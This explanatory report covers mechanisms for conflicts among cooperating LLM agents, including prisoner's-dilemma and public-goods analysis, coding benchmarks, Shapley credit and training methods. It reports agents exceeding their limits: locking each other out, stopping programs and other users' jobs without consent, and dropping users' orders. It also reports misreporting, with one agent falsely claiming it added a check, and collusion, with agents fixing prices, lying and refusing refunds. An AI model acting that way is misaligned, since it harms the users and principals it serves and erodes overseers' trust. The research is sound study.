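# Credit, trust scores, sanctions and arbitration among cooperating LLM agents

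## Why agents that work together can still have conflicting interests

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and can exchange messages with other agents. Several agents may share a codebase or a budget, or trade in the same market, while each follows its own instructions. An action that helps one agent follow its instructions can make it harder for the others to follow theirs. Researchers have proposed managing these conflicts with mechanisms such as credit for contributions, trust scores, refusal to deal with bad partners, sanctions, contracts and arbitration. Most of the ideas come from economics and experiments with people. The tests on LLM agents mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

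For example, two coding agents might work in the same repository, the store that holds a program's source code and its history. One must add a backup step to the code that saves images. The other must make images editable, which requires changing the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source libraries.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agents here may have one principal (a single development team) or two (say, two departments that share the code). An agent's utility is a number for how well an outcome serves its goal, so the first agent's utility is high if the backup step works and the job stays within budget. Collective welfare is the sum of all the agents' utilities. It measures how far the agents achieve their goals, not their wellbeing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced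 AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the word "welfare".

Now suppose the two agents work for different departments, and each has a fixed allowance of computing time. After making its change, an agent can spend part of its allowance tidying the shared code by updating the tests and leaving notes on what has moved. Tidying reduces the utility of the agent's own task by 1 unit and saves the other agent work worth 2 units. An agent that neither gives nor receives help ends up with 1 unit.

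### Two agents: the prisoner's dilemma

If both agents tidy, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If neither does, each keeps its 1. If only one tidies, that agent ends with 0 and the other with 3. Cooperating here means tidying, while defecting means taking the action that benefits oneself but harms the group. In each cell below, A's utility comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
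| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test LLM agents. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a version of the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives the history.

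Agent A must choose without knowing what B will do. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A 1 more in either case, so A does not need to predict B's choice. An action that gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do, is called strictly dominant. B's payoffs mirror A's, so defection is strictly dominant for B as well, and the two agents get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

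Each defection gives the defector 1 and takes 2 from its partner, so their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3 when one agent defects and to 2 when both do. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because payoffs of 3 and 0 average 1.5, less than the 2 each agent gets when both cooperate.

Most games have no dominant action, so game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a more general concept. It is a combination of actions, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because an agent that switches alone rises from 2 to 3. The two mixed outcomes are not equilibria either, since the lone cooperator can switch and move from 0 to 1. The game's only equilibrium is therefore stable but worse for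 both players than mutual cooperation.

Letting the agents talk does not help by itself. Even if each promises to tidy, the payoffs stay the same, and defecting still gives an agent 1 more whichever action the other takes. Tewolde and colleagues therefore leave non-binding talk off their list of mechanisms that can resolve a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate.

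The argument does not depend on agents being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players with any goals, even generous ones, can fall into the same trap if their goals differ. In the story above, an LLM agent that serves its principal faithfully has no interests of its own, and it defects because its department gains. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that making each agent loyal to its principal cannot prevent conflict where the principals' interests diverge.

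Instructing both agents to maximise collective welfare would resolve the dilemma between them but recreate it between their principals, who write the instructions. With those instructions, each agent would compare a total of 4 for cooperating against 3 for defecting when its partner cooperates, and 3 against 2 when its partner defects, so cooperation would become the dominant action. But a department that leaves its own agent selfish while the other department instructs its agent to maximise collective welfare gets 3 instead of 2. Tewolde and colleagues object similarly to prompting or training models to be kind. In their tests, recent models instructed to maximise their own points almost always defected when they played once and no mechanism was in place.

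### Four agents: a public good

Many shared tasks involve more than two agents, and the harm from one of them spreads thinly over the rest. The standard model is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write it as follows. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens (units of money here, nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model processes) and puts some number *g* of them into a common project. Player *i* then earns

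πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

The first two terms are what the player kept. The last is its return from the project, which is the same for every player regardless of who contributed. Fehr and Gächter set *n* = 4, *y* = 20 and *a* = 0.4. In a coding example, the players could be four agents with 20 units of computing time each, and the project could be a test suite that all of them rely on.

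A token put into the project costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6. It also returns 0.4 to each of the other three players, so the group gets 1.6 for 1. The condition on *a* ensures that giving is a private loss, because the giver gets back less than 1, and a collective gain, because the group gets back more than 1. The results below assume that each player gives either everything or nothing.

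| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

When all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pool holds 80 and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps its 20, the pool shrinks to 60. That player earns 20 + 24 = 44, and the three contributors get 24 each. Economists call a player who takes the return without contributing a free rider. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the same figures for their version of the game and compare it to a public park, which everyone prefers clean but where each visitor finds it easier to leave their rubbish behind.

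Giving nothing is the dominant strategy because a player always earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do. If the other three give, a player earns 32 by giving and 44 by keeping. If two of them give, the amounts are 24 and 36; if one gives, 16 and 28; and if none give, 8 and 20. The same is true for all four players, so the only Nash equilibrium is the bottom row, where nobody gives and each player earns 20.

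People tend to contribute about half their tokens in the first round and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes this pattern from several earlier experiments and uses it as the human benchmark for LLMs. In the groups that Fehr and Gächter gave no means of punishing each other, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the tenth and last round. At least with people, the equilibrium of contributing nothing is therefore a fair guide to where unrestrained play is heading, though not to where it begins.

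The larger group also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a poor result. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that ends up with 0 knows who caused it. In the public goods game, a total of 60 tokens may mean that one player gave nothing, or that all four gave 15. The total alone is therefore not enough for a mechanism meant to reward or penalise individuals.

### Conflicts that happen by accident

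Many clashes between agents do not come from conflicting interests. In each *CooperBench* task, two agents add features that were designed and checked to work in the same program. Both agents fail if their changes cannot be merged, so neither gains by obstructing the other. Yet pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong models of 2025, succeeded on only 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. The agents answered questions late or not at all, made false assumptions about their partner's plans, and overwrote code in the belief that it would merge cleanly.

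Hammond and colleagues call failures between agents with the same goals "miscoordination" and reserve the word "conflict" for agents whose goals differ. To illustrate miscoordination, they put two copies of GPT-3.5 in simulated traffic. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Everyone pulling right is a Nash equilibrium, as is everyone pulling left, and either works, so the drivers only need to know which side to choose together. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise trace clashes between LLM agents to two separate causes, diverging objectives and differing knowledge.

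A rough test for telling the two kinds of clash apart is whether the clash would disappear if every agent had full and timely knowledge of what the others were doing. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) comes close to running that test. It studies agents that pick tasks in one codebase and sometimes redo work that a teammate has already finished. When the agents had a shared record of tasks and "advisory leases", notes by which an agent claims a task for a while, the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's fell from 0.78 to 0.00, and the number of distinct tasks finished per round more than tripled. Agents could have ignored the leases, but the leases work because no agent gains by doing a job twice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same notice would achieve nothing, because A does better by defecting even when it knows B's move for certain.

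Agents need to know about each other's work at the right level of detail. When the *CooperBench* agents could message each other, their edits had textual conflicts less often, but the agents completed no more tasks. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) examines changes that merge without textual conflict but still break the program, because one agent's change relies on behaviour that the other's has altered.

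Incentives don't help with accidents of this sort, because a fine for a failed merge would give an agent another reason to avoid an outcome it already had reason to avoid. From outside, however, an accident can look like a conflict of interest. Some *CooperBench* agents seemed to defect when they broke explicit promises about where they would edit, but the broken promises harmed them as much as their partners. Other cases combine accident and conflict. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with orders to rewrite one program in different languages took each other's edits for sabotage.

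The balance between miscoordination and conflicts of interest is probably shifting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that the same abilities may worsen conflicts of interest. Anthropic's trials with groups of up to 80 agents building a game provide some evidence for the first prediction. Two earlier models got few of their proposed changes into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The newer Sonnet 5 got most of its changes in while its agents worked on the same files. Better coordination of this kind does not change the payoffs in the two tables above.

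### What the mechanisms change

In this report, credit is the share of a joint reward, or the number of points, that an agent receives for its contribution. A trust score is a number that a system computes from an agent's record to decide how far to rely on that agent. Reputation is what other agents know or say about an agent's past conduct. Refusal means declining to deal with an agent or to accept its request. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for what it did, such as a fine, a rate limit or a suspension. Arbitration is a binding decision, by a rule or a third party, on conflicting requests or on a dispute.

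Credit and sanctions change the payoffs, and so do contracts, under which agents pay each other according to what each one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 1.5 for every defection lowers the payoff for defecting from 3 to 1.5 against a cooperator and from 1 to −0.5 against a defector. Cooperating gives 2 and 0 in those cases, so it becomes dominant. Trust scores and reputation change the information agents have. This has no effect in a single encounter, and according to Tewolde and colleagues, reputation sustains cooperation only if players see enough of their partners' past and are likely to play again. Refusal changes the set of possible partners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, walking away, which gives less than mutual cooperation and more than mutual defection. If walking away gives 1.5, it is the best reply to a defector,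 so defection is no longer dominant. Arbitration changes who decides, as does a mediator, a third party that agents can let decide for them, by a rule they know in advance.

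## What happens when nothing restrains the agents

In one of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, three agents had access to a machine running a program's Python back end. One agent had orders to rewrite the back end in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The agents ran on the same model, did not know about each other at first, and had four hours. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several Claude models.

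The finished back end could be in only one language, so at most one principal could get what it had ordered. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation serves both players well. The agents could still choose how much to damage each other's work and whether to ask a human which order should stand.

All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the machine, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. They grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic counts an episode as settled by force if an agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

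In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent reasoned privately that Rust would probably win, so it should not be seen to pick the measures. The other two agents lost, conceded politely and dropped their users' orders. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that such a truce fails two of the three users. Two users would have lost under any settlement, but none of the three had agreed to the contest or its measures.

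Because Anthropic created the conflict on purpose and the agents had full administrator rights, the shares don't measure how often agents fight in ordinary use.

### Overuse of shared resources

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that asked less often would have eased the congestion but would probably have lost its place to the others.

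Anthropic attributes the flood to uniformity. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to make the same choice, so when one chooses badly, most of them do. In another experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

Giving the agents something that tells them apart is sometimes enough to help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with groups of nine agents, each of which could send a request to A or B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When the researchers showed each member of a group a different random number, nine of 24 groups met both minimums. The total number of requests to A hardly changed, but the requests were better spread across the groups.

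Overuse can also build up slowly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four agents a shared store of energy and told each to keep its own electricity on. Every agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a surplus of 7.25 by day, which left it 2.75 short, so the four together were 11 short. They could draw on the store, which held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Each day the store refilled according to its level *S*:

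refill = r × S × (1 − S/60)

The refill is zero when the store is empty or full, and greatest when it is half full, at 15*r*. With *r* = 0.917, the store can regain up to 13.75 kWh a day, which is more than the agents need, and groups running GPT, Gemini and Grok models all kept it in good condition. With *r* = 0.611, it can regain at most 9.17 kWh a day. The agents drew too much, and in 29 of 30 runs they emptied the store within 24 rounds. Because an empty store does not refill, they then had to rely on costlier power from the grid. At the start, the decline would have stopped if each agent had saved only about 0.46 kWh a night.

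Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested players would do. Such players preserve the store without any agreement if they value each round at 95 percent of the one before, but drain it if they value each round at 90 percent. An agent told to keep its power on for the whole run has good reason to be patient, so a conflict of interest explains only part of the result. Poor planning, or a poor grasp of how the store refills, would cause the same decline. When the models reasoned at greater length, Gemini groups overused the store much less, but GPT and Grok groups did not clearly improve.

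These groups were small, and all their members had the same instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both the group size and the instructions. They asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for repeated games. For half of the strategies, the prompt told the model to serve the group, and for the other half, to serve itself. The same model then turned each strategy into code. The code plays without calling the model again, which made groups of up to 256 players feasible.

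In their public goods game, a contribution costs the player 1 unit. The game doubles it and divides the total equally among all the players, so the group gains 1 unit overall, whatever its size. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 0.5 and loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97.

Willis and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0 percent, the lowest total the game allows, to 100 percent, the highest. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT strategies collapsed when the share with the cooperative prompt fell to around 40 percent. GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the minimum. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more, and welfare held up even in groups that contained only selfish strategies. But a model's record in one kind of dilemma is a poor guide to its record in another. In a game about a renewable resource,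 Gemini groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when every member had the cooperative prompt.

The users who choose the prompts also respond to results. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom repeatedly compared earnings with another user and was more likely to copy that user's model and prompt if the other user had earned more. The table gives the averages near the end of 2,000 generations of copying.

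| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative prompts, groups of 4 | Cooperative prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Renewable resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the collective risk game, the group averts a disaster if at least half its members contribute. The worst outcome is falling one contributor short, because the other contributions are then wasted. The 23 percent in the table is no better than the 24 percent that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes.

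In a mixed group, a selfish player usually earns more than a cooperative one, so users copy it. Small groups offer some protection because chance makes a few of them wholly cooperative, and those can do much better than the rest. If half of all users were cooperative, 1 in 16 random groups of four would be wholly cooperative, but almost none of the groups of 64 would be. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any motive other than payoff, so its results indicate a direction of pressure and are not a forecast.

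### Teams compared with a single agent

A single agent that serves everyone is a useful baseline because it has no partner to exploit or misunderstand. Khatua and colleagues made this comparison in *CooperBench*, where pairs of coding agents succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

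Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist, which they call a failure of expectation. In 32 percent, an agent did not keep a commitment. In the remaining 26 percent, communication broke down, for instance because an agent never answered a question.

None of these causes is a conflict of interest, since even the agents that broke commitments gained nothing by it. One agent reported that it had added a check to the code when it had not, and its partner could not tell because it was working in a separate copy. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents exchange commitments a partner can verify, such as the exact lines they will edit. Early planning also helped. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of runs that opened with a plan, compared with 51.5 percent of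 the others.

Agents that serve different people do have reasons to compete. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent acting for all the users with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four users each wanted a change merged into a program before its release. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of urgent patients who were seen in time, counting only cases where the clinic also found a new slot for the patient they displaced.

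| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging before release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Much of the loss came from inaction. When computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders for food or booked trips, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73.1 percent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent without it.

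In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the interference freed the budget for more valuable work. Punishing all interference could therefore lower collective welfare, but users couldn't be sure their jobs would finish if all of it were allowed.

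The remedies that worked were specific to each setting. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then reached 95.3 percent, well above the single agent. In the computing setting, the researchers added a team lead, which had no jobs of its own and was told to create the most value by the end. Teams with a lead beat those without one at every size, even if the lead could only give advice. This remedy relies on agents giving way when another user's job is worth more. Agents in the experiment often did, but a principal who wants its own job finished could instruct its agent to ignore the lead.

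Teams can also do worse than a single agent when all their members share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. On Mythos Preview, programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less on two less capable models.

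Srinivasan and colleagues trace the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to do what each would have done alone. Each coder kept to its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the patients it would miss, and try to fix the problem. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher after controlling for those three behaviours, which therefore statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of five models.

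Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. In the sepsis task, appointing one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, raised the team's score by 26.4 points. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15.2 points, and doing both raised it by 31.8. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

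### What a mechanism has to supply

Naming a leader does not always help. In Anthropic's trials with groups of agents building a game, using a prompt to make one agent the CEO had little effect. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to a lack of authority, since the CEO could not cancel work or control budgets. But the advisory leads in *Worse Together* had no control over jobs either, and their teams improved. It may matter more that those leads, like the safety lead, had a definite goal for the group's result and could judge everyone's work against it.

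To prevent accidents, a mechanism has to make somebody responsible for the joint result and inform the agent that is about to act. Conflicts of interest require more. The migration agents needed a ruling on whose order came first, under a rule their principals had accepted. The job queue needed a limit or a price on requests. In a large public goods game, the mechanism has to make up almost all of what a contributor loses, 0.97 of every unit in a group of 64, because the contributor gets almost nothing back.

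Better models might make some of this unnecessary. In the migration experiment, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, and most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Dozens of episodes with older models never settled. But Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models can resort to force sooner. In the game-building trials, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely by staying out of each other's files. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview had the widest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the narrowest on the recommender task. Recent models also still defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues.

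Agents can also coordinate at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without one.

Capability aside, much depends on what developers train their models to do. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Training agents to resist exploitation may therefore also lead them to exploit others. Anderson also expects trouble from training on cooperative tasks if it rewards each agent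 for how much it seems to have contributed. Agents would then have reason to free-ride, claim credit for others' work and hide their own work so that others could not claim it.

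## Dividing credit according to contribution

Splitting the reward equally, whatever each agent did, avoids the rewards for apparent contribution that Anderson warns about, but it invites free riding, as in the public goods game. If four agents share a reward equally, work that costs one of them 3 and adds 8 to the reward brings that agent only 2. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes the same incentive in a software team of agents, where the agent that writes the code can save computing costs by reasoning less and rely on the quality of the others' work.

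The incentive gets weaker if the reward depends on everyone's effort and partners are unreliable. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) derives the smallest share of a team reward that makes a costly effort worthwhile. With the settings of its main test, two agents can earn a total team reward of 1, and the effort costs each agent 0.45 in query costs and forgone reward. An agent whose partner makes the effort with probability *p* then needs a share of at least 0.45/*p*. An equal split is enough if *p* is at least 0.9. If *p* is 0.8, each agent needs about 56 percent, so no split gives both agents enough.

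Rewarding agents for visible activity, such as messages or tool calls, encourages useless work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes coordinating agents that start helper agents with nothing useful to do because their reward includes a bonus for working in parallel. Some of the methods it covers reward a tool call only if the whole task turns out well.

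### The Shapley value

An agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which the result improves when it joins, and this depends on who is already there. If agent A alone achieves 4, agent B alone achieves 2, and both together achieve 10, then A contributes 4 when it joins first and 8 when it joins second. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging an agent's marginal contribution over every possible joining order, which here gives A a credit of 6 and B a credit of 4.

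| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

For a set *N* of *n* agents, let *v*(*S*) be the value that a group (or coalition) *S* achieves. Agent *i*'s Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* without agent *i*, including the empty one. The second bracket is *i*'s marginal contribution to *S*, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

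The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions. The credits add up to the value that all the agents achieve together (efficiency). Agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit (symmetry). An agent that never adds anything gets no credit (the dummy or null-player condition). If a job consists of two separate tasks, an agent's credit for the job is the sum of its credits for the tasks (additivity).

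In the public goods game with four players, dividing the group's whole return by Shapley value would remove the incentive to free ride. Each token adds 1.6 to the return whatever the others do, so each player would receive 1.6 per token contributed. A player who gives all 20 tokens would earn 32, and one who keeps them would earn 20, compared with up to 44 when the return is split equally. The system would have to track how much each player contributed.

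The rule works less well when contributions depend on each other. Suppose extra effort by B would raise the joint result from 10 to 12 but use 1.5 worth of B's resources. B's Shapley value would rise only from 4 to 5, because B shares the improvement with A, so B would lose by making the effort. Leave-one-out credit instead gives each agent the difference between the full team's result and the result without that agent. B's credit would then rise from 6 to 8, which is more than the 1.5 it uses. But leave-one-out credits do not add up to the joint result. Before B's extra effort, A's credit is 8 and B's is 6, a total of 14, while the joint result is only 10.

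The two rules also treat duplicates differently. If either of two agents could achieve 10 alone and they achieve no more together, each has a Shapley value of 5 and a leave-one-out credit of 0. Shapley credit therefore rewards an agent for duplicating another agent's work, and an operator who entered one of the two agents twice would collect two thirds of the reward.

### Shapley-Coop: negotiating over contributions

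In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), self-interested LLM agents use this idea to bargain over payments. Before acting, each agent estimates roughly what the group could earn if everyone cooperated, then judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others. It asks for payment if the action would help them and offers compensation if it would harm them. Each proposal follows a fixed format that states an amount and a reason, and agents can accept, refuse or make a counter-offer.

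After the task, each agent adds up what the group earned, estimates what the group would have earned without that agent, and uses the difference to claim a share. The agents then negotiate a final division. The method is named after the Shapley value, but its formula for this step replaces the agent's contribution to each coalition with its leave-one-out contribution. Since the weights add up to 1, the result is leave-one-out credit. In the example above, A would claim 8 and B would claim 6, and they would have to negotiate the total down to 10.

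In the simplest test, the Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever so that the other can leave by a door. The agent at the door gains 10 and the one at the lever loses 1. Going to the door is never worse for an agent than going to the lever, but if both go to the door, both lose 1. Cooperation produces 9 in total, so each agent's Shapley value is 4.5, and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. Agents running DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. With only the reasoning before the task, they cooperated but often divided the gain unfairly. With the full method, they cooperated and received payoffs close to 4.5.

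In a second game, four heroes had ten turns to defeat a boss with 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 health points. A hero earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or for taunting, which draws the boss's attacks away from the others. The team also earned a bonus for winning quickly with few deaths. The published figures appear to cover three runs at each health level. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes dealt too little damage to win any of the nine runs. With Shapley-Coop, they won eight and taunted far more often. Hua and colleagues do not report results for heroes who used only the reasoning before the task, without the payments, so some of the improvement may come from the prompts to consider the group's total rather than from the payments.

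The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the heroes' shares of the reward and the shares that Hua and colleagues expected from their contributions. The gaps are calculated from the published shares, and the equal-split column is added for comparison.

| Boss's health | Equal split | Reasoning before the task only | Full Shapley-Coop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
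| 2,500 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The full method came closest at every level, but the heroes' expected shares were all between 22 and 30 percent, so an equal split would have been nearly as accurate at the middle level.

Contributions differed more in ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a range based on its lines of code, design decisions, documents and bug fixes. In a project to build a body-mass calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half the fixes, but received 25 percent of the reward, below its range of 31 to 47 percent. The chief technology officer made two decisions and also received 25 percent, above its range of 5 to 12 percent. In a second project, a painting app, four of the six roles received a share within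 their range. The programmer on that project demanded 40 percent because no app would exist without it and settled for 35, while the chief executive asked for 20 and ended with 5. The test does not show whether the division of rewards improved the software.

A promised payment also changes behaviour only if the agents expect to receive it. Once the agent has escaped through the door, it has no reason to hand over 5.5 unless the payment is binding, as it is under a contract.

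### Credit for agents and messages in training

Developers can also use credit to train agents, by making actions that earned credit more likely. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert a score for the whole system into credit for single messages. When a run succeeds, the method divides the run's score, a number between 0 and 1, among the agents by Shapley value. To find out what a coalition of agents would have achieved, it replays the run up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From there it replaces the outside agents with a fixed baseline and lets the coalition's agents respond afresh.

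The method then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which could be another LLM, labels each message +1 if it pushes in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushes the other way, and 0 if it does neither. For an agent with credit φ and *k* messages, a message with label *s* receives

φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)],

where s̄ is the agent's average label and λ, at most ½, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a credit of 0.6 and sent three messages, labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = ¼, they receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. These add up to 0.6, so an agent cannot increase its total by sending more messages. If the agent harmed the result, φ is negative, and the messages that did most to advance the harm receive the largest penalty.

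A failed run scores 0, so dividing its score would reveal little about who was at fault. The method instead looks for the first message that put the run off track. A judge checks whether the run was still viable halfway through. If it was, the search continues in the later half, and if not, in the earlier half, so a run of 64 messages needs about six checks. Training then teaches the model to prefer a better message at that point. Later messages that tried to repair the damage can still earn approval. But repairs can also lead the search to the wrong message, because it relies on a run staying off track once it has gone off track.

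Yang and colleagues proposed this method but left the experiments for later. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a related method called SHARP, which trains a planner and several workers, all running on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Each agent's reward depends on whether the team's answer was right, whether the agent's own tool calls were valid, and whether the answer would still have been right without that agent, which is again leave-one-out credit. Across four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.6 percent, compared with 30.8 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward. On one of the sets, accuracy was 47.0 percent without individual credit, 47.6 when only the planner received it, 48.0 when only the workers did, and 50.8 when all of them did.

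After SHARP training, 13.0 percent of workers' contributions improved the answer and 4.4 percent made it worse, compared with 11.0 and 5.5 percent before. More than 80 percent made no measurable difference. Some of these were probably wasted effort, but leave-one-out credit also gives 0 to two workers who both found the crucial fact.

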